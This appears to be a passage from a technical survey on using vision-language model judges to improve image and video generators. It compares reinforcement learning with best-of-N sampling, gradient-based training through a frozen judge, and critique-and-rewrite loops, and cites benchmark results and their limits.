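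The search by a person is weaker evidence than the other checks because one labeller judged several images of the same prompt in a row, and a single mistaken "correct" ended the search. But such mistakes would favor the untrained generator, so they can't explain its failure on positions. The other five rows of the table also show a gap of at least 34 points on positions.

The untrained generator usually draws the wrong layout for position prompts, and choosing among its images cannot help when none is correct. According to the automatic evaluators, 32 images from the untrained generator included a correct one for only 64.6% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 78.0%. Editing an image step by step does not rely on getting the right layout by chance, which may be why Jaiswal and colleagues found that it beat parallel sampling on spatial prompts.

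Training helped much less on prompts with two counts, such as "three books and four bottles". It raised single-image success on these from 9.9% to 16.1%, and people put best-of-16 sampling 18.3 points ahead of a single image from the trained model. No training prompt had more than one counted object, which may be the reason, although Bhatnagar didn't test this.

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of prompts. About a fifth of Bhatnagar's prompts ask for a position, which is close to GenEval's share. Without such prompts, generating sixteen images and using an ordinary VLM to pick the best one would work about as well as training.

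### Prompts that only one generator solves

Bhatnagar tested whether the untrained generator eventually catches up, as the sampling view predicts, by giving both generators 128 tries on each of the 156 prompts that were hard for at least one of them, and 32 tries on each of the rest. Both generators solved 362 of the 398 prompts, neither solved 13, the trained one alone solved 20, and the untrained one alone solved 3. A person checked the images for the prompts that only one generator solved. Some cases depended on how to interpret a colour or a count, and after the labellers agreed on written rules, the trained generator alone solved 20 prompts and the untrained one alone solved 5.

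Bhatnagar then gave the untrained generator 1,024 tries on each of the 20 prompts. It solved ten, including "five teddy bears" and "a crown right of a sunflower". Eight of the ten unsolved prompts specify both a position and unusual colours.

The generator may still be able to produce correct images for those ten. If it succeeds on 0.3% of tries, it has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 1,024. People also checked only the images that both automatic evaluators had accepted, so they could have missed some successes. But a correct image is of no practical benefit to a user who would have to generate thousands to get one green laptop.

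The trained generator solved more prompts than the untrained one, even with 128 tries each. This differs from the pattern in language models, where the trained model often can't find solutions that the original could.

### Why the automatic evaluators disagreed

The VLM evaluator accepted 95.0% of the correct images from both sources, but its mistakes favored the VLM picker. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong images the picker had chosen and only 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model. In the repeat, these error rates were 40.9% and 6.7%.

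This happens because the picker selects one image out of sixteen, so when its choice is wrong, the error tends to be one that VLMs overlook. For one prompt that specified a position, the VLM evaluator accepted a picked image of a computer mouse lying in a bowl. Two other VLMs made the same kind of error. Idefics3-8B, from another model family, accepted 32.2% of the wrong picks and 17.7% of the wrong images from the trained generator. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original evaluator, accepted 33.1% and 14.6%. Raising the original evaluator's threshold hardly helped.

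The detector evaluator, in contrast, exaggerated the benefit of training. It accepted 89.7% of the correct trained images but only 78.9% of the correct images chosen by best-of-16. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours, and the evaluator used the same colour classifier as the training reward. When Bhatnagar replaced that classifier with one trained elsewhere, much of the difference remained. The trained generator may have learned to draw colours that are easy for any classifier to identify object by object.

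On the 796 images of the first human check, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind according to people, 10.8 points behind according to the detector, and 0.5 points ahead according to the VLM. Requiring both evaluators to accept an image did not cancel their errors, as the gap was then 10.1 points. The evidence against the VLM is stronger because its error was clear in both checks, while the detector's was within chance in the repeat.

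A comparison of training with sampling can therefore favor either one, depending on the evaluator. Using a different model as the evaluator, as Jaiswal and colleagues did, removes only part of the problem if both models are VLMs. Measuring the evaluator's accuracy on randomly chosen images doesn't establish how accurate it is on the images a search selects, because those are not random.

### What each option costs

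A trained image takes as long to make as an untrained one, 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Best-of-16 with the VLM picker takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, nearly all of it for generating the images. If training takes H GPU-hours, it pays for itself after

3600 × H / (28.7 − 1.75)

prompts. That is about 134,000 prompts for every 1,000 hours. The maintainer of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that this version took about 2,000 hours, which gives 267,000 prompts. A newer method reports the same GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster H100 processors. Even if each of those hours counts as three, training would pay off after about 36,000 prompts.

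A popular image service would reach any of these numbers quickly, but someone illustrating one book never would. Sampling can also use less compute. Stopping all 16 images at step 16 of 40 and finishing only the two the picker rated highest gave the same accuracy as full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute, although Bhatnagar identified this setting only after seeing the test results.

Training also reduces variety. By a standard measure of diversity, 32 images for a prompt amount to about 3.1 clearly different pictures after training, compared with 4.3 before. Variety falls even among correct images, which matters to a user who wants several versions to choose from.

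### When both generators get many tries

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) gave the trained and untrained generators the same number of tries, up to 128 per prompt. They tested the same public Flow-GRPO version, along with generators trained by three other methods, on GenEval 2. They used the benchmark's own metric, the Soft-TIFA geometric mean, to pick the best image, which corresponds to Bhatnagar's perfect picker.

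| Tries per prompt | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

By this metric, four images from the untrained generator already beat one from a trained generator. With equal numbers of tries, the untrained generator overtook the one trained with Flow-GRPO between 16 and 32 tries, and it eventually overtook those trained with the other three methods. The unified model BAGEL showed the same reversal. Reinforcement learning improved its single images but lowered its score at 64 tries from 0.717 to 0.689.

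Wang and Ying explain this with quantiles. Let Q(u) be the score below which a share u of a generator's images for a prompt fall, and let ΔQ(u) be the trained generator's quantile minus the untrained one's, averaged over prompts. The advantage of training with N tries each is then

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

With one try, the weight N · u^(N−1) equals 1 everywhere, so all images count equally. With 128 tries, half of the total weight falls on the best 0.54% of images. Training can therefore raise the average score and still do worse than the untrained model at 128 tries, if it improves typical images but makes the best ones rarer or worse. On the longest GenEval 2 prompts, with nine or ten atoms, training barely changed the score of a single image, and all four trained versions of Stable Diffusion scored below the untrained model at 128 tries.

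The reversal doesn't happen in every case. The trained generators' advantage shrank with more tries but never disappeared when the task was to render requested text, and it stayed roughly constant when the reward was a model of human preferences.

Bhatnagar also compared the two generators at equal numbers of tries and found no reversal. With a perfect picker, the trained generator's lead fell from 26.8 points with one try to 11.8 with 32. On the hard prompts, it still led by 14.1 points with 128 tries. The two studies probably disagree because of their prompts. Bhatnagar's follow the templates used to train the generator, while GenEval 2's are longer and more varied. The scoring also differs, since Wang and Ying give partial credit and Bhatnagar counts each image as right or wrong.

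Wang and Ying did not have people label the images. The reversal remained when they used one VLM to pick images and another to evaluate them, but Bhatnagar's human checks show that a VLM evaluator tends to accept another VLM's wrong picks. An untrained generator makes more wrong images that a VLM could pick by mistake, so human evaluators might find a smaller reversal or none.

The last column of the table suggests that the loss of rare successes is avoidable. Ordinary training rewards each image for its own score. Wang and Ying's Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO) instead rewards an image for how much it raises the expected best score in a group. For groups of size k, this is the average best score of groups that include the image minus the average best score of groups that don't. QUPO combines these values for every k up to 16. An image that beats all the others earns much more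 than one that is slightly better than average.

The resulting generator stayed ahead of the untrained one up to 128 tries. When Wang and Ying limited k to 1, which restores the usual objective, the reversal returned. QUPO's lead still shrank from 0.048 with one try to 0.015 with 128, so enough sampling could provide most of the same benefit.

### Does training only reweight?

Much of the evidence fits the view that repeated sampling would find the images that training reaches. On four fifths of Bhatnagar's prompts, a handful of images from the untrained generator can replace one from the trained generator. With more tries, the untrained generator also solved half of the prompts that only the trained generator had solved at first. On GenEval 2, the untrained generator outperformed the trained one when both had enough tries.

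The simplest version of the view predicts too few correct images after training. At the KL-regularised optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar estimated this factor at about six. If that factor applied to every prompt, 61.5% of the trained model's images would be correct, but 68.0% were. The estimation method accounts for only about 1.7 points of the difference.

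The failure is clearer when prompts are separated by type. Multiplying the odds by six would raise success on position prompts from 16% to at most about 54%, but the trained generator reached 78%. On prompts with two counts, the same factor would allow up to 40%, but the generator reached only 16%. Training evidently taught some skills much better than others. These results don't rule out reweighting in a looser sense, since real training stops before the optimum and uses the same model weights for all prompts.

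Because all prompts share the generator's weights, training on some prompts can greatly improve results on others. On position prompts with objects that the reward detector couldn't recognise, single-image success rose from 22.0% to 92.4%. The reward could never have reinforced a crown to the right of a sunflower, for example, so the generator must have learned something about "right of" from other objects. Describing training as reweighting each prompt's outputs separately leaves out this transfer.

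Bhatnagar also tested which sampling steps account for the improvement, using 33 prompts on which training had helped a lot. When the trained generator took the first 8 of the 40 steps and the untrained one finished the image, 89% of the benefit remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. The early steps set the coarse layout of a picture, which fits the large gains on positions.

Training mostly makes rare successes common, as the sampling view holds, and nothing here proves that the trained generator draws anything the untrained one never could. But making rare successes common can be worth more than that view suggests. For positions, training replaced repeated sampling that no user would carry out, including for objects the reward did not cover.

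Neither study includes a generator trained on a VLM's score, so whether such training would have the same effect is unknown. An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same generator on the same prompts, one with the detector's score as the reward and the other with a VLM's. Each copy would then be compared with best-of-N sampling from the untrained generator, with the same VLM picking the best image. People would label the selected images, and results for the position prompts would be counted separately.

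Either outcome is plausible. In the two human checks of best-of-16, people put the trained generator 37 and 39 points ahead on positions, while the VLM evaluator put it only 6 and 10 points ahead. A VLM that accepts so many misplaced objects could give a poor training signal for placement. But group-relative training only needs the judge to rank images for the same prompt. Bhatnagar's VLM pickers scored a correct image above a wrong one for the same position prompt 87 to 89% of the time, with correctness determined by the automatic evaluators. That may be enough for learning to start, though the ranking could get worse as the generator changes.

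## Feedback as gradients: differentiating through the judge

A VLM computes its score from the pixels through differentiable operations. Reinforcement learning uses only the score, but a developer who has the judge's weights can use the score's derivatives to train the generator.

### From a "yes" to a weight update

Most current generators don't denoise pixels directly. They denoise a latent, which is a compressed array of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent z_0 into an image x. The judge receives x with a question q, such as "Are there exactly two cats?", and the reward is the log-probability of the desired answer:

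R = log p("Yes" | x, q)

The software then works backwards from R. Differentiating through the VLM gives ∂R/∂x, which has one number for every colour value in the image. Differentiating through the decoder gives ∂R/∂z_0, and differentiating through the denoising steps gives ∂R/∂θ, the gradient for the generator's weights θ. The optimiser then moves θ a small distance in the direction that raises R, while the VLM and the decoder stay frozen.

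Taking the logarithm of the judge's probability keeps the gradient large for images that clearly fail. Suppose the judge chooses only between "Yes" and "No", p is the probability of "Yes", and ℓ is the difference between the raw scores from which the VLM computes the two probabilities. The derivative of log p with respect to ℓ is 1 − p, which is 0.90 for an image with p = 0.10 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.99. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) instead used the gap between the two probabilities, whose derivative is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 at p = 0.10 and only 0.02 at p = 0.01, so the clearest failures contribute very little.

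Going back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because the derivative of each step depends on the intermediate values inside the network. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains a video generator with 25 denoising steps, goes back through only the last K of them and treats the latent z_K as a constant. With the chain rule written out, the truncated gradient is

∇_θ R ≈ (∂R/∂x) (∂x/∂z_0) Σ_{k=1}^{K} (∂z_0/∂z_(k−1)) (∂z_(k−1)/∂θ)

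The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the step that outputs z_(k−1). The factor before it carries that effect through the remaining steps to the finished latent.

Raising K from 1 to 4 steps increased the generator's score on the video benchmark VBench-2.0 from 53.16 to 55.38 and its memory use from 56 to 75 GB per processor. Going from 3 steps to 4 added only 0.33 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs.

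Truncation also biases the gradient. In Bhatnagar's experiment with an image generator, most of the benefit of training came from the first 8 of 40 steps, which set the layout. A gradient truncated to the last four steps has no term for those early steps. The early steps still change, because all steps share the same weights, but the update doesn't account for whether they change for the better.

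### What a gradient adds to a score

Group-relative training needs several images per prompt and gets no training signal when they all receive the same score. A gradient can be computed from a single image and gives a direction for raising its score. It is also more detailed than the score, which is one number for the whole image. For an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the gradient contains about 3.1 million numbers, one for each colour value.

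Using one video per prompt also saves time. On the same 16 processors, a training step took 24 seconds with *Diffusion-DRF* and 75 seconds with Flow-GRPO, which has to generate a group of videos for each prompt.

Using gradients doesn't change what the loop rewards, however. The optimum p* derived in the discussion of the sampling view is the same for any method of maximising that objective, so a perfect optimiser would reach it with either gradients or scores. Gradients make the search easier because the generator doesn't have to produce a correct image by luck before it can learn from one.

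The search is local, though. Following the gradient can turn three cats into two only if each small change along the way raises the judge's probability, and that probability may be no higher for a picture with two and a half cats than for one with three. Reinforcement learning compares finished images, so it doesn't need a smooth path between them.

### One instruction at a time

Luo, Granskog and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Process Image Generation*, avoid the long chain of denoising steps altogether. They let the generator make an image without tracking derivatives, add some noise to it, and have the generator remove the noise in a single pass. With t running from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, the noisy latent is z_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, where x_0 here is the clean latent and ε is the noise. The velocity that the network G should predict is ε − x_0. The clean-image estimate is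 then

x̂_0 = z_t − t · G(z_t)

If the prediction is right, the noise cancels and x̂_0 equals x_0. The judge evaluates this estimate, so the gradient passes through only one generator step, which can be an early, noisy one. But the estimate is rough when there is a lot of noise, so the judge may be answering a question about a blurry image.

They tested the method on CommonsenseT2I, a benchmark whose prompts imply a fact without stating it. A pen in a cup of water, for example, should look bent. GPT-4o wrote a question to check for the implied fact, and the VLM Idefics2 supplied the gradient. The table shows the percentage of final images that GPT-4o judged correct. The expanded prompts are GPT-4o's more detailed rewrites of the originals.

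| Generator | Plain prompt | Plain prompt + gradient | Expanded prompt | Expanded prompt + gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 24.4 | 44.5 | 50.7 | 62.0 |
| Flux Dev | 17.8 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 58.2 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that the generator improved in general, because Luo and colleagues trained a separate LoRA (a small set of add-on weights) for each combination of prompt, question and answer. Some of the missing knowledge also came from GPT-4o, whose question supplied the fact that the pen should look bent. For both generators, rewriting the prompt helped more than using the gradient alone, and combining the two helped most.

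Luo and colleagues argue that gradients can find images that would be extremely hard to sample. That would be strong evidence against the sampling view, but they compared their method only with plain and expanded prompts, not with best-of-N. Training one add-on took up to three minutes. At the reported 0.3 seconds per image, Flux Schnell could have made about 600 images in that time for a judge to choose from.

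Changing the generator's weights seems more useful than adjusting the latent of a single image, because the trained weights can be reused. Optimising one image took 66 seconds with weight changes and 56 seconds with latent optimisation, and both used similar amounts of memory. But latent optimisation has to start again for each new image, while the trained weights could be reused at 0.3 seconds per image. After training on one picture of a living room from the viewpoint of a robot vacuum cleaner, the generator also lowered the camera in an art museum and a café. These are only a few example pictures, so they don't show how reliably such weights transfer.

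### Steering a generator with fixed weights

Gradients can also steer a generator while it makes an image, without changing any weights. Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, estimate the clean image at every denoising step, decode it, score it and carry the gradient back to the current latent z. For text-to-image generation, the update is roughly

z_new = z + η (v + λ ∇_z R) + noise

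where v is the generator's own velocity, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reward. They show that this approximates sampling from a distribution proportional to p(x | c) · exp(λR). That is the same reweighted distribution as p*, with λ in place of 1/β, so the gradient helps the sampler find high-reward images that the generator already gives some probability.

The method raised the GenEval score of Flux from 0.64 to 0.81 and that of Qwen-Image from 0.83 to 0.91. On prompts that specify a position, Qwen-Image improved from 0.27 to 0.47, but position remained its weakest category. Flux improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on counting.

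It isn't clear how much of this came from the VLM. The reward R combines several models, and the VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, contributes only the probability it assigns to an answer that GPT-5 derived from the prompt. Another component, HPSv2, was trained on human choices to predict human preferences, so the method still relies on human labels. Susladkar and colleagues measured the VLM's contribution only for image editing, where adding it last raised the match between the edited image and the text from 26.5 to 29.8. They also show a failed attempt to add two yellow flowers to a hand, and explain that the reward becomes uninformative when the VLM can't count small objects.

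### Judges trained on human labels

Many other gradient methods train the judge first, usually on human ratings. Li and colleagues collected 67,000 human labels on generated videos and used them to fine-tune a VLM with two billion parameters. They then trained the video generator OpenSora 1.2 using the judge's gradient. The sample videos flicker less and follow instructions better, but they report no measurements of the improvement.

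*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) provides much stronger evidence that gradients from a VLM can help. Annotators rated images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and a 27-billion-parameter VLM learned to reason about an image before giving a probability to each score. A 9-billion-parameter VLM then learned to predict the same probabilities without the reasoning. The reward is the average score under these probabilities, which is differentiable, unlike a score written as text. In blind comparisons on 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the generator's images from after training more often than those from before, by 41.3 percentage points.

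In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained judges with up to 26 billion parameters. The judge is asked whether a new image is better than a good earlier one, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes". They call the training reinforcement learning, but the generator learns from the gradient of this probability. The judges learned from preference pairs, together with reasons written by another VLM, SEED-VL 1.5. Wu, Gao and colleagues describe the overall approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suggests that people chose the winners.

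| Method | Judge | Human ratings behind the judge's training for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Frozen Idefics2 or Qwen2.5-VL | None |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | Frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None, but uses real videos |
| Susladkar and colleagues | Frozen Qwen2.5-VL-3B with other reward models | Yes, through HPSv2 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned 2B VLM | Yes |
| Jin, Cai and colleagues | Trained 9B VLM | Yes |
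| Wu, Gao and colleagues | Trained 1B to 26B VLMs | Probably |

### Diffusion-DRF: a frozen judge that explains its answers

*Diffusion-DRF* is the most thorough test of gradients without human ratings. The generator is Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video model, and the judge is an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training set contains 5,077 real videos with captions. The generator makes a video from each caption, and a language model turns the caption into questions about whether the video matches it, has plausible physics, and looks good. For physics and visual quality, the judge also sees the real video for comparison.

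Each question has a target response, which Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote once before training. It consists of a "Yes" followed by an explanation of about 50 tokens. Training minimises the average of −log p over all the tokens in these responses:

L = −(1/M) Σ_i Σ_t log p(y_(i,t) | v, q_i, y_(i,<t))

Here v is the generated video (together with the real one where the question uses it), y_(i,t) is token t of the target response to question q_i, y_(i,<t) is the part of the target before it, and M is the total number of tokens. Training measures how well the judge would predict the existing text from the generated video, without having the judge write anything. If an explanation mentions a turtle's brown shell, the word "brown" is easier to predict when the video shows one, so that word contributes a gradient towards a brown shell.

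Training raised the overall VBench-2.0 score from 52.99 to 55.38, and three runs averaged 55.44 with a standard deviation of 0.26. A simpler version with one yes/no question, "Does this video match the prompt?", reached 53.70, about the same as the 53.55 for VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences.

A further experiment, which included or left out the explanations and the real videos separately, shows where the rest of the improvement came from. It used two video collections, OpenVid-1M and VideoUFO.

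| Feedback on the full set of questions | OpenVid-1M | VideoUFO |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.99 | 52.99 |
| Answers only | 53.02 | 53.10 |
| Answers and explanations | 53.15 | 53.22 |
| Answers, with real videos | 53.30 | 53.54 |
| Answers and explanations, with real videos | 55.38 | 55.15 |

Explanations alone added almost nothing, and real videos alone added little. Their content also mattered. The score fell to 52.47, below that of the untrained generator, when each question came with an explanation taken from another video, and it was 53.06 when the real video belonged to a different caption. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same real videos reached only 53.42, so the generator was not simply copying the footage.

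The method therefore needs no ratings, but it does need real footage that matches every training caption, which is a substantial source of outside information. The result is good evidence that a frozen VLM can turn such footage into useful feedback, but much weaker evidence that the VLM's judgement is enough by itself.

Most of the improvement was also in physics, not prompt-following. The overall score is the average of five categories, and physics rose from 48.40 to 56.85, which accounts for 1.69 of the 2.39 points gained overall. Controllability, the category closest to following instructions, rose only from 26.59 to 27.98. Other kinds of reward training raised physics almost as much, but several lowered creativity. The creativity score fell from 53.79 to 49.64 with VideoAlign and to 44.71 with Flow-GRPO, whereas *Diffusion-DRF* raised it slightly, to 54.58.

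Flow-GRPO's overall score was 50.64, below that of the untrained generator. The same method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.95 on GenEval with a different reward, so this result shouldn't be taken as evidence that learning from scores fails in general. A fair comparison would train two copies of a generator with the same judge, questions and computing budget, one using the scores and the other using the gradients.

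People noticed an improvement in prompt-following. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the trained generator in 29% of comparisons and the untrained one in 17%, and called the remaining 54% a tie. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 19 points. The annotators did not compare the trained generator with VideoAlign or the other training methods.

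Larger judges gave better results, with overall scores of 53.10, 53.72 and 55.38 for judges of one, three and seven billion parameters. This fits the recognition view, in which the judge's ability limits the improvement. But the smallest judge came from a different model family, and three results are weak evidence of how a judge of 70 billion parameters would perform.

### What gradients require, and where they go wrong

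Gradient methods need access to the judge's weights, which rules out commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. The judge must also fit in memory alongside the generator. *Diffusion-DRF* used 75 of the 80 GB on each of its 16 processors, even though it used a lighter decoder and showed the judge only 10 of each video's 49 frames. Gradient methods therefore tend to use smaller judges than loops that exchange scores or words.

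Differentiating through the judge also requires a differentiable path from the generator's weights through the pixels to the judge's answer. Diffusion and flow models have such a path, but models that write graphics as code don't, because they generate discrete tokens, which can't vary by small amounts.

Even with all of this in place, the gradient can point the wrong way. It measures how the VLM's answer responds to small changes in an image, but training a VLM to answer correctly about the images in its training data doesn't ensure that this response is sensible. Because an image has so many colour values, tiny effects can add up. Suppose that the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10, and that changing any one colour value over its full range would shift the raw score difference ℓ by 0.0001 on average. If all 3.1 million values move by 1% of their range in the direction that favours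 "Yes", ℓ rises by about 3.1 and the probability rises to 0.72, even though a person might see no difference between the two images.

Training a generator gives some protection against this because its weights can't set every pixel independently, but the generator can still learn a style or texture that the judge wrongly rewards. Luo and colleagues found a more visible error when they drew a red line on each image to show the VLM how thick a cartoon's outlines should be. The generator sometimes made the outlines red.

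*Diffusion-DRF* tested how well its gradients targeted real faults by damaging small parts of 200 videos with blur, noise or frozen frames. The damaged parts made up about 10% of each video. They received 25% of the total gradient when the feedback included explanations, and about 13% when it consisted of yes/no answers alone. Explanations clearly helped direct the gradient, but three quarters of it still fell on undamaged parts.

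Feedback that was too narrow or based on too few frames could make the generator worse. Training on the physics questions alone reduced the creativity score from 53.79 to 37.04. When the judge saw only two frames of each video, the overall score fell to 50.83, two points below the untrained generator's.

The full method eventually collapsed too, after about 3,000 steps. It reached its best result after 1,500 steps, while VideoAlign peaked at 500 and then declined. The longer training took 158 GPU-hours, 3.2 times VideoAlign's 50. Longer explanations made the problem worse. With explanations of more than 100 words, the score fell from 54.85 after 2,000 steps to 51.89 after 3,000.

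A developer therefore has to know when to stop training, and the judge's own reward isn't a reliable guide. *Diffusion-DRF* used VBench-2.0 scores to choose each method's best checkpoint and then reported those same scores, which probably inflates the results of all the methods a little. A developer without such a benchmark would need some other outside check to stop in time.

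## Feedback as words: critiques and rewritten prompts

A text-to-image generator takes text as input, so a written critique can go straight into the next prompt. The critique can help correct a single image at test time or become training data.

### Correcting one image in several steps

In each round of the test-time loop of Jaiswal and colleagues, described earlier with the two-cats example, the verifier answers a yes/no question about each concept in the prompt. The critic reads these answers, the image, the prompt, its own earlier instructions and the number of steps left, then chooses one of its four actions. When every stream has stopped or the budget has run out, the loop returns the image that the verifier scored highest.

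In one of their runs, the prompt described a lively pink flamingo spreading its wings as it danced in a rainforest, but the first image showed a flamingo grazing in a field. The editor moved it to a rainforest. The critic's next instruction was to make the flamingo more animated, and the editor made the picture look like an animation. So the critic went back one image and changed the instruction to a bird that spreads its wings and dances, which worked.

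Jaiswal and colleagues compared the loop with best-of-N, giving each method the same number of calls and the same verifier. The table shows the percentage of seven-concept ConceptMix prompts for which the final image showed every concept correctly.

| Generator | Calls | Best-of-N | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 12 | 51.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12 | 55.4 | 63.7 |

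Qwen-Image gained much less when the prompt contained only one concept, going from 92.8% to 96.5%. The gain also depended on what the prompt asked for. On T2I-CompBench, another benchmark of prompts that combine objects and attributes, a VLM rates each image out of 100. Qwen-Image's average rose from 63.1 to 76.9 on prompts about depth, such as one object hidden behind another, but didn't rise for colours or textures, where it was already above 90.

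Extra rounds helped more than extra streams. On a sample of Qwen-Image prompts with five to seven concepts, the success rates in percent were:

| Calls | All in parallel | All in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 |

Eight calls in sequence beat sixteen in parallel. The sixteen parallel images may still have included a correct one that the verifier overlooked, but Jaiswal and colleagues didn't report how often that happened. In Bhatnagar's study, the picker caused most of best-of-16's shortfall.

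People also compared the two methods on 150 prompts, with three judging each pair of images. They preferred the loop's image in 58.7% of comparisons and the best-of-N image in 41.3%. On the seven-concept prompts, where the automatic evaluation showed a gain of 16.9 points, the human preference was more modest, at 54.7% to 45.3%. The two measures needn't match, since people may also prefer an image for its looks.

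### What the editor contributes

The loop for Qwen-Image includes Qwen-Image-Edit, a separately trained model that the best-of-N baseline doesn't use. Some of the gain may therefore come from this second model rather than from the critique. The gains were smaller for the two commercial generators, for which Jaiswal and colleagues list no separate editor, but those tests also used smaller budgets and fewer prompts.

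An editor alone is not enough. Jaiswal and colleagues gave GenArtist, an older system that also uses tools such as object detectors and layout planners, the same generator and editor as their own loop, and it scored lower.

A cleaner test comes from Visual Jenga, a task in which a model has to remove the objects from a scene one by one in a physically plausible order. Both methods used GPT-Image-1.5 as the editor. One made four parallel attempts at each removal and kept the best, while the other used the critic's comments to improve the next attempt. People judged 36 of 56 scenes fully correct with parallel attempts and 43 with feedback. The difference must come from the feedback or from chance, and a gap of only seven scenes leaves chance possible.

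Rewritten prompts can also help without an editor. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* had a critic revise the prompt whenever an image failed, then generated a new image from the revision. One pass raised the GenEval 2 score of Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, from 31.8 to 38.9, and a second raised it to 41.5. Part of this gain could come simply from trying again. The critique probably accounts for a good part of the 16.9 points, but nobody has measured how much. One could test this by giving the editor a generic instruction, such as "make this match the prompt", and measuring how much of the gain remains.

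Equal numbers of calls also don't mean equal time, because the budget leaves out the VLM. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) timed a loop with a single critique and at most one new image. The loop took an average of 50.6 seconds per prompt, including 39.7 seconds for the critique. A single image took 4.1 seconds, so the generator could have made about twelve images in the time the loop took, although a judge would still have had to choose among them.

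A better critic helps somewhat. In a test by Jaiswal and colleagues, the success rate was 66.3% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B as critic, 69.7% with their usual Gemini model and 72.3% with a GPT-5 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 74.0%, but it was also the evaluator on this benchmark, which may have inflated its result. The remaining failures came from both the verifier and the editor. In one, the verifier didn't notice that a giraffe lacked the heart shape the prompt asked for. In another, the editor couldn't put a carrot in front of a pine tree despite a clear instruction.

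### Changing only the prompt

*MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompt instead of using an editor. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt according to general advice for image generators, and turns the original into a list of yes/no questions. Google's Imagen 3 then generates an image, and a VLM answers the questions about it. For every "no", the VLM explains the fault and suggests a change to the prompt. When a user asked for square apples on a tree with circular leaves, it suggested describing the apples as cuboids and the leaves as coin-shaped. A second critic looks at the whole image and proposes more general improvements.

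When a language model rewrites a prompt, it may "correct" unusual requests, such as square apples. So another model checks every new prompt against the questions and fixes anything that departs from the original request.

Maestro chooses the best image by having a VLM compare each new image directly with the best one so far, rather than by using a score. The VLM repeats each comparison several times and in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever image comes first. The loop keeps the winner, so a poorly rewritten prompt can do lasting damage only if the judge prefers the image it produces.

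Wan and colleagues tested Maestro on prompts for which none of eight images generated from the original wording got a perfect score. The table shows average scores from yes/no questions on two sets of these prompts, with at most eight images per prompt.

| Method | Hard PartiPrompts | DSG-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| One rewrite, without seeing an image | 0.855 | 0.815 |
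| OPT2I, which rephrases the prompt to raise this score | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Maestro | 0.921 | 0.882 |

Wan and colleagues selected prompts whose original wording had failed, so the comparison with the original is somewhat unfair. The lead over OPT2I is more convincing, since OPT2I directly optimizes the score in the table. But the evaluator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, belongs to the same family as the Gemini 1.5 models used in the loop, and the human comparison involved only three people.

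### Generators that read the critique

Both of these loops need another model to turn the critique into an edit or a new prompt. *Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator to read the critique directly. The generator, a version of the small open model SANA-1.0, receives the prompt along with up to three of its earlier images and a comment on each.

To teach an image generator what written comments on images mean, Li and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 6,000 prompts and checked them with an object detector. They used a template to turn each fault into a short sentence, stating, for example, how many cats the image showed and how many it should have shown. They then trained the generator to produce a correct image from a prompt, some faulty images and the comments on them. They also trained a vision-language model (VLM) to write the same kind of comment.

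The GenEval score was 0.62 for single images, 0.75 for best-of-20 and 0.81 for up to 20 images with feedback. On prompts that specify position, the three scores were 0.19, 0.54 and 0.66. The method also beat two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning combined with best-of-20, so the extra training doesn't explain all of the gain. However, the training prompts followed GenEval's templates, and the comments came from a detector like the one GenEval uses for scoring. The generator learned to respond to a few kinds of comment and might not respond to free-form critiques.

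Written critiques are easier to use when a model writes vector graphics or web pages as code. Such a model is usually a language model, so it can read its earlier code and a critique of the rendered picture, then write a new version. A critique such as "move the circle to the left" may require changing only one number, which leaves the rest of the drawing unchanged. An image editor may change other parts of the picture too, for example by turning a chair brown while removing a cat. But the code still has to be rendered before each critique, because faults such as overlapping text on a web page may be hard to spot in the code.

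### Putting the critique into the weights

Wu and colleagues use critiques mainly to train the generator to make the same images from the original prompt that it would otherwise make only from the rewritten one.

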